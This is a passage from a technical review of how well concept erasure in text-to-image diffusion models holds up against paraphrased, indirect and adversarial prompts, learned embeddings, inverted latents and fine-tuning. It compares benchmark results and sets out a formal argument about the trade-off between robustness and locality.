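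Most erasure methods start from the target's name. The prompt "a loyal pet with a wagging tail" contains no token for "dog", so an edit such as UCE's has little effect on it. But after the text encoder mixes information across tokens, the vectors for "pet", "wagging" and "tail" together describe a dog well enough for the U-Net to generate one.

Indirect prompts can bring back an erased concept because the U-Net has learned which things appear together. For example, Xiong and colleagues still got trees from the prompt "a road" after erasing trees. They call this problem latent concept persistence. Their single illustrated example shows that the problem exists but not how often it occurs.

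Erasure inside the image network is more likely to work against both paraphrased and indirect prompts. Receler's small erasers act on the visual features from each cross-attention layer, and the features of a dog may be much the same there whichever words produced them.

### Receler's test on ten kinds of object

Huang and colleagues designed a test that later papers have reused. It covers the ten classes of CIFAR-10: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. For each erasure method, the procedure is as follows:

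1. Erase one class from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and repeat with a fresh copy for each class, which gives ten erased models.
2. Generate 150 images of the erased class from the simple prompt "A photo of {class}".
3. Ask ChatGPT for 50 paraphrased prompts for the class, and generate another 150 images from these.
4. Generate 50 images for each of the nine other classes, using their own paraphrased prompts.
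5. Run an object detector, GroundingDINO, on every image to check for the requested class.

One paraphrase for "airplane" describes a black stealth bomber flying low over a desert at dusk. Huang and colleagues say the target "may not be explicitly mentioned" in these prompts, so some may contain its name. If so, the test is easier than one that uses only descriptions.

The detection rate on simple prompts is $\text{Acc}_E$ and the rate on paraphrases is $\text{Acc}_R$. Both are target detection rates, so lower is better. The papers' wording can mislead readers here. Xiong and colleagues describe $\text{Acc}_E$ as the percentage of successful erasures, and Huang and colleagues use similar words while noting that lower values are better. But the unmodified base model has an $\text{Acc}_E$ of 99.1 per cent in Xiong and colleagues' table, and it has erased nothing. (The non-target images give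 a third figure, $\text{Acc}_L$, for which higher is better.)

Huang and colleagues also tested which parts of Receler help with paraphrases. Adding its adversarial training lowered $\text{Acc}_R$ from 26.3 to 17.6 per cent. This training used learned vectors and none of ChatGPT's sentences, so the improvement is good evidence that resistance to one kind of rewording can extend to another.

### How the ranking changes on paraphrases

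Xiong and colleagues reran the test with a different detector, OWL-ViT, and tested two more methods, MACE and their own. Both groups tested AC (Ablating Concepts), which trains a model to draw a broader or neutral concept in place of the target. The table gives average target detection rates, in per cent.

| Method | Simple, Huang and colleagues | Paraphrased, Huang and colleagues | Simple, rerun | Paraphrased, rerun |
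|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.1 | 87.9 | 99.1 | 87.2 |
| MACE | – | – | 0.4 | 13.8 |
| Semantic Surgery | – | – | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| UCE | 17.1 | 42.4 | 2.3 | 28.2 |
| Receler | 14.9 | 17.6 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| AC | 88.5 | 80.2 | 3.3 | 47.6 |
| ESD (ESD-u in the rerun) | 17.1 | 39.9 | 12.5 | 39.4 |

On simple prompts in the rerun, MACE ranks first, and five of the six methods leave the target in fewer than 4 per cent of images. On paraphrases, MACE falls to third, behind Semantic Surgery and Receler, and the share of images that still show the target ranges from 2.0 to 47.6 per cent across methods. AC beats ESD-u by 9 percentage points on simple prompts but loses to it by 8 on paraphrases. Receler's lead over MACE is less certain than the other differences. If each class had 50 paraphrased images, the lead is 19 images out of 500 and could be due to chance.

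Semantic Surgery's figures include the effect of its feedback loop, but its advantage on paraphrases does not depend on the loop. Without it, Semantic Surgery scored 6.4 per cent on paraphrases, still ahead of MACE, UCE, Receler and AC, and 4.0 per cent on simple prompts, behind all four.

The most extreme result is AC on "bird". The detector found no birds in the images from simple prompts, but it found them in 82 per cent of the images from paraphrases. The base model's rate on those paraphrases was probably 90 per cent. The paper prints 100, but its three base-model figures for "bird" appear to be in the wrong order, because the 87.56 given for simple prompts is too low to fit the stated average. With either figure, AC hardly affected the paraphrased requests.

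The two groups' results differ greatly for some methods. AC left the target in 88.5 per cent of images from simple prompts in the first test and 3.3 per cent in the rerun. The groups probably configured AC differently, for example by choosing different substitute concepts. The change of detector can't explain the difference, since both detectors found the target in nearly all of the base model's images. The gap between simple and paraphrased prompts is more stable, at 23 to 27 percentage points for ESD and UCE in both tests and under 8 points for Receler.

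### EMMA: prompts that never name the target

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, extended this kind of test from ten concepts to 206. Their benchmark covers 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and seven categories of unsafe content, such as violence and self-harm. It uses five kinds of prompt for each target:

- **Name.** The target's ordinary name in a short template, such as "an image of cat".
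- **Prefix.** The name fused with another word, such as "cutecat". There are ten of these per target.
- **Variant.** Ten synonyms, aliases or nicknames, such as "kitten". Celebrities and artists have none.
- **Short description.** Five single sentences that avoid the name.
- **Long description.** Five expanded versions of the short descriptions.

ChatGPT wrote the variants and both sets of descriptions. The long description for "dog" begins "A loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail", and one for the Converse logo mentions black canvas high-tops with a star in a circle. Some of these paraphrases are close to indirect prompts. The long description for Van Gogh names two places where he painted and lists subjects such as sunflowers and cypresses, so an image could match much of it without imitating his style.

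The researchers generated 30 images per prompt with five methods. AC, ESD, UCE and MACE ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4. FMN (Forget-Me-Not), which trains a model to pay less attention to the target's name, ran on version 2.1. EMMA reports the share of images without the target. The table converts its results for objects into the percentage of images in which the target was detected.

| Model | Name | Prefix | Variant | Short description | Long description |
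|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, version 1.4 | 94.3 | 76.1 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| AC | 83.5 | 73.1 | 59.4 | 74.3 | 78.8 |
| ESD | 10.3 | 9.0 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| UCE | 17.4 | 13.2 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
| MACE | 1.4 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Base model, version 2.1 | 92.7 | 73.1 | 56.0 | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| FMN | 94.2 | 74.7 | 58.2 | 74.1 | 78.8 |

As before, MACE does best when the prompt names the target but loses its lead when the prompt describes the target instead, this time to UCE. AC erases very little, which matches Huang and colleagues' result for simple prompts but not the result of the rerun. FMN has no measurable erasure effect.

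These rates, like locality scores, have to be compared with the base model's. The base model draws the target in only 59.1 per cent of the variant images, so MACE's 9.5 per cent is about a sixth of the original rate. For long descriptions, the rate falls from 76.8 per cent to 29.5 per cent, which is 38 per cent of the original.

This matters even more outside the object category, where the base model often fails to draw the target from a description. The next table gives MACE's target detection rates in all five categories, with the base model's in brackets.

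| Category | Name | Long description | Share surviving, name | Share surviving, long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.4 (94.3) | 29.5 (76.8) | 1% | 38% |
| Celebrities | 2.7 (89.7) | 2.4 (7.5) | 3% | 32% |
| Artists' styles | 3.6 (67.8) | 6.9 (10.9) | 5% | 63% |
| Unsafe content | 18.6 (52.9) | 34.5 (39.4) | 35% | 88% |
| Logos | 10.2 (42.7) | 10.5 (15.8) | 24% | 66% |

Wei and colleagues point out that high erasure scores on descriptions of celebrities mean little, because the base model cannot draw the right person from a description. The same reasoning applies to styles and logos. On EMMA's long descriptions of styles, the base model shows the style in only 10.9 per cent of images, and nearly two-thirds of these detections remain after erasure with MACE. MACE still scores 93.1 per cent on these descriptions, close to its 96.4 per cent on style names.

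Detector error probably inflates some of these surviving shares, because erasure does not remove false positives. Wei and colleagues measured this error for objects by labelling 50 images per method for each of four targets. They compared the objects their detector reported in each image with those people saw, using an overlap score that equals 1 when the two sets match exactly. The score was 0.97 for the base model and between 0.65 and 0.70 for MACE, UCE and ESD. Part of this fall may come from the prompts, since the base model's images came only from prompts that named the target, while the erased models' images also came from descriptions. Even so, the detector is too unreliable to establish that UCE's 26.2 per cent on long descriptions is better than MACE's 29.5. Detector error is much less likely to account for MACE's rise from 1.4 to 29.5 per cent.

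EMMA also tests locality, using random concepts and five similar ones that ChatGPT chose for each target. For objects, the base model produced recognisable images about 94 per cent of the time in both groups. UCE scored 93.4 per cent on random objects and 86.0 per cent on similar ones, while MACE scored 91.6 and 79.4 per cent. UCE therefore did less damage to similar objects than MACE, and its rate on descriptions was at least comparable.

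### Is this robustness, or completeness on more prompts?

A paraphrase test has the same form as a completeness test but uses different prompts, and researchers disagree about which prompts belong to which test. Huang and colleagues use the I2P prompts to test robustness, while Xiong and colleagues use them to measure efficacy.

Testing on paraphrases can help a developer choose between settings that perform almost equally on simple prompts. Xiong and colleagues varied Semantic Surgery's activation threshold, normally 0.5, with the feedback loop switched off. Raising it to 0.95 increased the detection rate from 4.0 to 4.5 per cent on simple prompts, but from 6.4 to 24.2 per cent on paraphrases. Lowering it to 0.05 left the rate on simple prompts at 4.0 per cent and reduced the rate on paraphrases to 3.5 per cent.

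A paraphrase test is best understood as measuring completeness on prompts the developer did not prepare for. It is therefore evidence of robustness only if the developer did not use those prompts during erasure. The neighbouring concepts in a locality test should also be held out.

The paraphrased rate should also be compared with the rate for simple prompts. In Huang and colleagues' test, the target still appeared in 92.9 per cent of FMN's images from simple prompts and 83.1 per cent of those from paraphrases. FMN had barely erased anything, and the base model's rate falls by a similar amount because the paraphrases are harder to draw, so the lower rate on paraphrases does not show that FMN is robust.

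Indirect prompts are harder to use in a completeness test, because the target's appearance is not always a failure. Good results on descriptions are also weak evidence that a method handles indirect prompts. A method can learn to recognise a description of a dog, but "a kennel at feeding time" contains no such description.

### How well ChatGPT's paraphrases represent users

The main object tests above use one language model to write their paraphrases, which makes hundreds of prompts easy to produce but gives them a shared style. EMMA's instruction for objects was to describe the target in one sentence without using its name or variants, and the resulting prompts read like riddles. A user who wants a dog from a model with dogs erased is more likely to try a breed, a misspelling, slang or another language. SEE's results for cars and buses after "vehicle" was erased suggest that naming a more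 specific kind can get around the erasure very effectively.

Wei and colleagues asked four native English speakers to match 94 of their descriptions to the right concept from five options. They chose correctly for 91 per cent of the short descriptions and 93 per cent of the long ones, though only 80 per cent for artists' styles. The test shows that most descriptions fit their targets, but not that people would write them or that an image generator can follow them. The speakers identified 93 per cent of the celebrities, but the base model drew them in only 4.0 per cent of images from short descriptions and 7.5 per cent from long ones.

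The instructions EMMA gave ChatGPT are least realistic for unsafe content. The long descriptions had to be indirect, subtle and "fully safe", which is the opposite of what a user seeking explicit images would write. This requirement also makes failures harder to interpret, because when a model draws something violent, the description may not have called for violence.

Small changes in prompts can have large effects on detection rates. The researchers produced the long object prompts by asking ChatGPT to add detail to the short ones, and ESD's detection rate rose from 32.4 to 38.3 per cent. For unsafe content, expanding the prompts raised the base model's rate from 24.7 to 39.4 per cent. If length alone can do this, having a different writer could plausibly change the results as much.

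An evaluator could measure that effect by collecting paraphrases from several language models and from people, and reporting a separate detection rate for each source. Prompts from real users would help too. An average over one writer's prompts could hide the fact that a method does well on ChatGPT's sentences but badly on everyone else's.

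## Robustness to adversarial prompts and to tests beyond the prompt

An average over prompts, whoever writes them, measures how well the erasure works for users who are not trying to defeat it. An attacker will discard the prompts that fail and keep the one that works, so a single prompt that reliably produces the target is enough to defeat the erasure.

Let $g(p)$ be the probability that the target appears in an image generated from prompt $p$. A paraphrase test estimates the average of $g$ over a list of prompts. Against an adversary, the quantity that matters is the maximum,

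$$\max_{p\in A} g(p)$$

where $A$ is the set of prompts the adversary could submit. The ε-robust unlearning of Wang and colleagues limits this maximum and lets $A$ include every possible prompt.

A finite test can show that this maximum is high but not that it is low, because an untested prompt may still produce the target. CLIP's text encoder has a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, so there are more than 100 trillion three-token prompts. The $3/n$ rule from the completeness tests limits the share of bad prompts only among prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, so it does not apply to an adversary, who chooses prompts deliberately.

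### What an attack success rate depends on

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial attempts after which the detector finds the target. What counts as one attempt varies. If the attacker may generate $k$ images and needs only one success, and each image has an independent chance $q$ of showing the target, the rate is

$$\text{ASR}=1-(1-q)^k$$

If $q$ is 2 per cent, the same model has a rate of 2 per cent with one image and 55 per cent with 40 images.

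The rate also depends on the attacker's access. An attacker with black-box access sees only the finished images and has little information to work with. White-box access includes the weights, so the attacker can examine the model's internal computations and feed it inputs other than text. Attacks also differ in whether they were adapted to the erased model under test or reuse inputs prepared for another model.

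Published rates for the same attack can differ widely. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ESD's erasure of nudity with the attack UnlearnDiffAtk. Nudity appeared for 20.42 per cent of the prompts before the attack and 76.05 per cent after it. *VisualErase*, which compares nine erasure methods on nudity under seven attacks, gives 5.6 per cent for ESD under UnlearnDiffAtk. Part of the gap comes from the detectors and prompts, since the base model's rate is 100 per cent in the first paper and 39.8 per cent in the second. But a large gap remains after dividing by the base model's rate, which gives 76 per cent and 14 per cent. The two groups probably also used different versions of ESD or different attack settings. Rates also vary with the target. In *VisualErase*, the same attack on ESD succeeds 32 per cent of the time for Van Gogh's style and 98 per cent for Taylor Swift's face.

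An evaluator should also run every attack on the base model. In *VisualErase*, one attack that uses learned embeddings produced nudity in 3.5 per cent of attempts on the base model, 46.5 per cent on ESD and 49.3 per cent on AdvUnlearn. The base model can draw nudity, so its low rate reflects a weakness of the attack. A rate of 3.5 per cent on an erased model would therefore be no evidence that the erasure had worked.

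### M-ErasureBench: adversarial prompts and other inputs

The tests in *M-ErasureBench* vary the type of input and the attacker's access separately. They cover the ten CIFAR-10 classes and three erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 150 ordinary prompts per class. GroundingDINO checks each image for the target. Besides text, the benchmark uses two other inputs:

- **Learned embeddings** are token vectors that represent the target, obtained from pictures of it.
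- **Inverted latents** are starting points for generation, recovered from existing pictures that show the target.

The table gives the percentage of images in which the target appeared.

| Input | Base model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 96.1 | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial prompts | 95.0 | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the base model | – | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
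| Embedding learned on the erased model | – | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Latent from the base model, empty prompt | – | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Latent from the erased model, empty prompt | – | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

Adversarial prompts more than doubled ESD's rate and doubled UCE's, but left Receler's almost unchanged. Receler's training includes adversarial inputs, so this is a success for the approach, though its harm to neighbour concepts is a separate matter. Receler's rate averaged 14.8 per cent but varied widely between targets. It fell to zero for cats, deer and horses but rose from 50.7 to 78.9 per cent for automobiles. UCE's worst target was also the automobile, at 72.7 per cent. Receler is therefore far better than UCE on average but no better on its worst target, and the worst target is what matters to a developer who needs every erasure to hold.

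Adapting the embedding to the erased model made the attack much stronger against Receler. Receler's rate was 12.4 per cent when the researchers learned the embedding on the base model and transferred it, and 56.0 per cent when they learned it on the erased model. Transferred attacks can also improve without extra access. A small change to how the researchers prepared the transferred embeddings raised ESD's rate from 41.2 to 74.0 per cent and UCE's from 35.7 to 54.2, though Receler's rose only to 15.1.

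The latent results are the highest in the table but harder to interpret. A latent recovered from a picture contains most of its information, and generating from that latent with the same model and no prompt is designed to return roughly the same picture. *M-ErasureBench* reports that the outputs closely resemble the reference images. A model that had never learned what an aeroplane is might also return the aeroplane, so a rate above 90 per cent does not prove that the erased model still has the concept. The practical harm is also smaller if the attacker only gets back a picture they already had.

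A better test pairs the latent with a prompt, which gives the erasure something to act on. When the prompt named the target, latents from the erased model gave rates of 57.5 per cent for ESD, 91.2 for UCE and 59.7 for Receler. Latents from the base model gave rates of 39.5, 34.7 and 28.0 per cent, still well above those for ordinary prompts. So starting from a latent that contains the target weakens the erasure, though by less than the results for empty prompts suggest.

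*M-ErasureBench* also proposes a defence, IRECE, which locates the part of a half-finished image where the target is forming and replaces it with noise. In the hardest latent test, IRECE lowered the rate from 92.9 to 35.1 per cent for ESD and from 94.4 to 42.2 per cent for Receler. The researchers call this setting white-box, but IRECE acts during generation, so the result applies only where the developer controls that process.

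### What a fixed list of 380 prompts can show

Xiong and colleagues tested Semantic Surgery on a fixed list of 380 adversarial prompts. The target appeared for about 4 of them (1.05 per cent), compared with about 15 (3.95 per cent) for MACE. This gap is unlikely to be chance, so Semantic Surgery probably resists prompts of this kind better than MACE.

This is useful evidence about people who copy known adversarial prompts, as many users of a public service might, but much weaker evidence about someone who studies the defence first. A fixed list cannot be adapted to every method, and the rise from 12.4 to 56.0 per cent for Receler shows how much adaptation can matter. For Semantic Surgery, an adapted test would focus on prompts that the method classifies as free of the target, because it leaves those prompts unchanged. The number of failures on a general list does not show how many such prompts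 exist.

An adversary can also reuse any prompt that worked. If one of the four failures reliably produces the target, the maximum over prompts is high regardless of the other 376. A published list becomes less informative over time because developers can tune their methods on it.

### Whether the concept is gone or only unreachable from text

A model may stop drawing churches because it has lost the ability to draw them, or because the word "church" no longer leads to one. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025; a different team from the developers of MACE) propose two models of erasure that correspond to these possibilities. In destruction-based removal, erasure makes images of the target less likely in general, which the paper's conference abstract calls a reduction in "unconditional likelihood", meaning the likelihood without any prompt.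 In guidance-based avoidance, erasure disturbs the process by which a prompt steers generation.

Bayes' rule makes the difference clearer. For an image $x$ and a prompt $c$,

$$p(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(c\mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how likely the model is to draw the image with no prompt, and $p(c\mid x)$ is how well the prompt fits the image according to the model. Avoidance changes $p(c\mid x)$ but leaves $p(x)$ high for pictures of churches, so a different input might still produce one. Destruction lowers $p(x)$ for all such pictures, so no input should reliably produce one, but it may also make the model worse at drawing similar buildings.

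Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects and three artists' styles. Five were UCE, RECE, STEREO and two variants of ESD (ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, ESD-u other parts of the U-Net). The other two change the weights more bluntly. Gradient ascent trains the model to make pictures of the target less likely. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the target better, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction.

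Several tests gave each erased model a chance to draw the target. In one test, the base model carried out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finished the picture. Another added extra random noise during generation, which lets the process depart further from its usual course. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object, in per cent.

| Method | Direct prompt | Adversarial prompt | Learned embedding | Extra noise | After 5 base-model steps | After 10 base-model steps |
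|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

Every method scored below 5 per cent on direct prompts, so a completeness test would barely distinguish them. The other tests show much larger differences between the methods, but their results are not always consistent. RECE resisted adversarial prompts about as well as gradient ascent did, but a learned embedding brought the target back in 58.2 per cent of images. STEREO looked almost as thorough as gradient ascent until the base model had completed ten steps.

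The noise test recovered objects from ESD-u more often than adversarial prompts did, even though it involves no search for a special input. Part of that success comes from the number of attempts, since the researchers made 24 images per prompt and kept the one that CLIP judged closest to the target. Ordinary randomness also had an effect. With the usual deterministic sampler (the procedure that carries out the denoising steps), the erased models drew the target close to 0 per cent of the time. With a standard sampler that adds some noise at each step, ESD-u drew it in 13.0 per cent of images, UCE in 16.9 and ESD-x in 20.4. Users can change the sampler without meaning any harm, so evaluators should state which one they used and test at least one other.

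Lu and colleagues also support the noise test with a mathematical argument that added noise gives a nonzero probability of generating the target. This argument is too weak to be useful, and the measured rates are much better evidence. With enough Gaussian noise, almost any picture has a nonzero probability, including pictures of things the model never learned.

### Visual tests need controls

Lu and colleagues also used inpainting, in which the model fills in a missing part of a picture. They reason that a model with no knowledge of the target should not be able to fill the gap correctly. After erasure, the classifier still recognised the object in 61.7 to 69.1 per cent of the completed pictures, compared with 77.7 per cent for the base model. But the classifier was given the whole picture, and the gap covered only about 19 per cent of it, so it could often have recognised a church from the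 part that the erased model had not drawn.

Their CLIP score for the filled region alone avoids this problem. It was 29.5 for the base model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for the task-vector method and 22.7 for STEREO. The task-vector method also filled in a recognisable piece of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, despite its good resistance to learned embeddings. But a model can continue a wall, a sky or a pattern of brushstrokes without representing what the whole picture shows. The test needs a control model that was never trained on the target, to show how well a model can fill the gap from the surroundings alone.

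The same applies to pictures that the base model starts. After ten steps, the broad layout may already be visible, and the erased model may only be adding detail. This can't fully explain the results, because the model erased with gradient ascent started from the same unfinished pictures and produced the target in only 3.2 per cent of them. But general damage could also lower that rate, since a model that draws everything badly will also finish churches badly. The classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52.2 per cent of images after gradient ascent and 52.8 per cent after STEREO, compared with 75.0 per cent after UCE. Asking each erased model to finish pictures of unrelated objects would show how much of the low rate is specific to the target.

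The researchers also examined what the models generated in place of the target. As the strength of erasure increased, gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to converge on one nearby concept, while the two ESD variants produced varied images like those a model generates without a prompt. This fits the two proposed models of erasure but supports them only moderately, because ESD's training objective is built around the prediction made without a prompt and would be expected to produce such images anyway. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the division is not absolute, and the mixed results for STEREO and the task-vector method suggest that most erasures combine some avoidance with some destruction.

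### VisualErase: recovery without any text

The most recent of these evaluations, *VisualErase* (October 2026), uses six attacks that work through prompts or embeddings, and also TINA+, which tests whether the target can reappear when the model receives no text. The table gives the highest success rate among the six attacks, then the rate for TINA+, both in per cent. A dash means the paper does not report that combination.

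| Method | Van Gogh: text-based | Van Gogh: TINA+ | Nudity: text-based | Nudity: TINA+ | Taylor Swift: text-based | Taylor Swift: TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 96.0 | 76.0 | 70.5 | 42.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ESD | 32.0 | 60.0 | 46.5 | 39.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| MACE | 56.0 | 72.0 | 17.6 | 43.2 | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 44.0 | 68.0 | 49.3 | 44.9 | – | – |
| SalUn | – | – | 0.0 | 47.5 | – | – |
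| STEREO | 4.0 | 46.0 | 1.1 | 47.5 | 0.0 | 94.0 |
| VisualErase | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |

STEREO and SalUn resist nearly every text-based attack meant to recover nudity, but TINA+ recovers it from them about as often as from the base model. A developer who ran only the six text-based attacks would have concluded that both methods had removed nudity almost completely.

The paper's own method trains the model on pairs of pictures of the same scene, one with the target and one without it. Starting from a noisy version of the first picture, the model learns to produce the second, both with a prompt and without one. The model seems to resist TINA+ because of the training without a prompt. In tests on Van Gogh's style, the TINA+ rate was 66 per cent after training only with prompts and 2 per cent after training only without them.

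These results answer one objection to text-free tests, which is that they merely return the original picture whatever the model has learned. If that were true, no method could score zero. But a zero doesn't prove that the concept is gone. A model that turns a Van Gogh into a realistic scene while leaving other pictures unchanged may still need an internal way to distinguish Van Goghs from other pictures.

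Largely the same researchers developed TINA+ and the method that performs best against it, so independent tests would help. The existing tests covered one artist, one celebrity and nudity. For Van Gogh, each attack success rate comes from 50 cases, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8 per cent. The celebrity figures overstate the attacks' success. The paper shows all eight images that its detector counted as successes under three of the text-based attacks, and says that none is recognisably Taylor Swift.

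### Whether light fine-tuning brings the concept back

None of those seven attacks changes the model's weights. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested two that do. They erased ten objects and five artists' styles with ESD and UCE, then briefly fine-tuned the erased models. One attack, which they call the ESD-attack, reverses ESD's training objective. The other uses DreamBooth, a common tool for teaching an image generator a new subject from a few pictures. The table gives the average percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object.

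| Erasure method | Before erasure | After erasure | After the ESD-attack | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

The ESD-attack restored ESD's erased objects to their original level. Every fine-tuning run that the researchers timed finished in under seven minutes on a single graphics card. However, they timed only "cassette player", which the base model drew recognisably in just 6.75 per cent of images, so the time needed to restore a well-drawn object may differ.

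Liu and Zhang conclude that the erased concepts had remained in the models in a suppressed form. The recovery rates are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because DreamBooth is designed to teach models new concepts, and Liu and Zhang did not test it on a model that had never known the erased ones. After DreamBooth, the UCE model drew recognisable chain saws in 98.5 per cent of images, compared with 77.25 per cent before erasure, so at least some of this ability was probably new. For styles, the average CLIP similarity after DreamBooth on ESD was 0.666, three times the base model's 0.219, which also suggests that the fine-tuning did more than restore what was there.

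The ESD-attack could be stronger evidence, since it does not rely on new pictures of the target in the same way. But the paper does not make clear whether the predictions that guide the fine-tuning come from the erased model or the original one. Recovery shows that much of the concept survived if the predictions come from the erased model, but if they come from the original, the erased model may just be copying the original, which still has the concept.

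A control would settle much of this. Let $n_{\text{erased}}$ be the number of training steps an erased model needs to draw the target at a chosen rate, and $n_{\text{never}}$ the number needed by a similar model that never learned it. The useful quantity is the ratio

$$R=\frac{n_{\text{erased}}}{n_{\text{never}}}$$

If the erased model relearns the target in 50 steps and the control learns it in 400, $R$ is 0.125, and the erasure left most of what the model needs in place. If $R$ is close to 1, relearning the target is about as hard as learning it for the first time. Training a full-size control model would be expensive, but researchers could use a small generator trained on data without one class. They could also fine-tune the base model on an invented object of similar complexity, but this comparison would be rougher.

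### Whether these tests belong in the criterion

Tests beyond the prompt matter most when a developer releases the weights, because anyone can then insert a learned embedding, start from a chosen latent, change the sampler or fine-tune the model. People routinely use DreamBooth and similar tools, and Liu and Zhang point out that better personalisation tools make erasure easier to reverse. A developer who has tested only text prompts has no basis for saying that a released model cannot produce the target.

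No erased model could pass the strictest version of this test, which requires erasure to be irreversible. With enough pictures and computing time, a person can teach an image generator almost anything, including concepts it never learned. A more sensible test compares the effort needed to recover the concept with the effort needed to teach it from scratch.

The tests also matter less if the base model is already public. Someone who wants Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw an erased concept can download the original, so they have no reason to attack the erased copy. Experiments on that model are useful for comparing methods, but erasing a concept from released weights improves security mainly when the developer never releases the base version.

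Most of these tests involve actions that users of a hosted, text-only service cannot take. *M-ErasureBench* calls white-box access "rarely realistic", and even its black-box tests require the attacker to insert an embedding or a latent into the erased model. But some services let users upload a picture for editing or fine-tune a model on their own images. For these services, tests of those functions are as relevant as tests of prompts.

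| What the user can do | Tests that bear on the risk |
|---|---|
| Type prompts | paraphrased, indirect and adversarial prompts, including adapted ones |
| Also upload pictures | inpainting and generation from inverted latents |
| Also fine-tune through the service | relearning under the service's limits, with a control |
| Download the weights | all of these, plus learned embeddings, other samplers and unrestricted fine-tuning |

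Evaluators who report robustness should therefore state what access to the model they assume an attacker has. For example, Semantic Surgery's low rate on the 380 prompts is relevant only to a hosted service. Evaluators should also report fine-tuning separately, because robustness as defined here concerns changes to the request, and fine-tuning changes the model.

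## The trade-off between robust erasure and locality

To draw a horse, a model needs an internal representation of one, and much of that representation, such as the four legs, hooves, long face and field, also serves for donkeys. An edit that only blocks the word "horse" can leave this shared part alone, but the model may then still draw a horse when someone asks for a jockey at a racetrack. An edit that blocks every input leading to a horse has to interfere with the representation those inputs share, which the model also uses for donkeys. If this is right, making erasure more robust makes it less local, especially when the target closely resembles other concepts.

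Many researchers have noticed this trade-off. Li and colleagues write in *AEGIS* that existing methods typically improve either robustness or retention and sacrifice the other. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* gives the example of robust methods that lose "tow truck" along with "garbage truck". Wang and colleagues claim that no method can avoid the trade-off, because the smallest possible loss of other concepts depends on how much the target overlaps with them inside the model. They support this with a theorem and, more convincingly, with an experiment on 13 methods.

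### Measuring the overlap between concepts

The argument starts from the activations that a prompt produces at one cross-attention layer of the U-Net, halfway through denoising. Averaging them over the positions in the image gives one vector per prompt, $\Phi_\theta(p)$, where $\theta$ stands for the base model's weights. The activation region of a concept, $R_c$, is the set of vectors from all prompts whose images show that concept. Separate points have no volume, so Wang and colleagues surround each one with a ball of radius $\rho$ and write the thickened region as $R_c^{(\rho)}$. The entanglement coefficient of a target $u$ is the share of its thickened region that also belongs to some other concept:

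$$\kappa(u,\rho)=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\left(R_u^{(\rho)}\cap\bigcup_{c\neq u}R_c^{(\rho)}\right)}{\mathrm{vol}\left(R_u^{(\rho)}\right)}$$

A $\kappa$ of 0 means that no other concept is near the target, and a $\kappa$ of 1 means that the target shares every part of its space with other concepts.

Nobody can compute such volumes directly in a space with so many dimensions, so the researchers estimate $\kappa$ from samples:

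1. Run the base model on 50 prompt templates for the target, for ten plausible neighbours and for three unrelated concepts, changing only the concept's name.
2. Keep the candidates whose average activation lies close to the target's.
3. Set $\rho$ to the median distance between two of the target's own activations.
4. Count the share of the target's activations that have a neighbour's activation within $\rho$.

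This gives 0.89 for "dog", 0.82 for "bear", 0.81 for "horse", 0.77 for "cat" and 0.27 for "castle". The radius is generous, since a donkey prompt counts as overlapping with a horse prompt if the two are as close as a typical pair of horse prompts. The ranking of the targets is fairly stable across layers and denoising steps, but the values vary. The estimate for "castle" is 0.77 at step 10 of 50, compared with 0.27 at step 25.

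### From overlap to a lower bound

The theorem rests on two main assumptions, smooth generation and minimum displacement. Smooth generation means that the probability that an image shows a concept changes by at most $L$ for each unit the activation moves, whether the movement comes from a new prompt or an edit to the model. Minimum displacement means that any edit that keeps the target's probability at or below $\varepsilon$ for every prompt must move each activation in the target's region by at least some distance $\Delta>0$.

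The derivation has three steps:

1. A prompt in the target's region produced the target before the edit and produces it with probability at most $\varepsilon$ afterwards. The probability has fallen by at least $1-\varepsilon$, so smoothness requires $\Delta\ge(1-\varepsilon)/L$.
2. A share $\kappa$ of the region also belongs to other concepts, so the edit moves activations for those concepts too. The average displacement over all non-target prompts is at least $\kappa\Delta$.
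3. If $\gamma$ is the developer's limit on that average, it must satisfy

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

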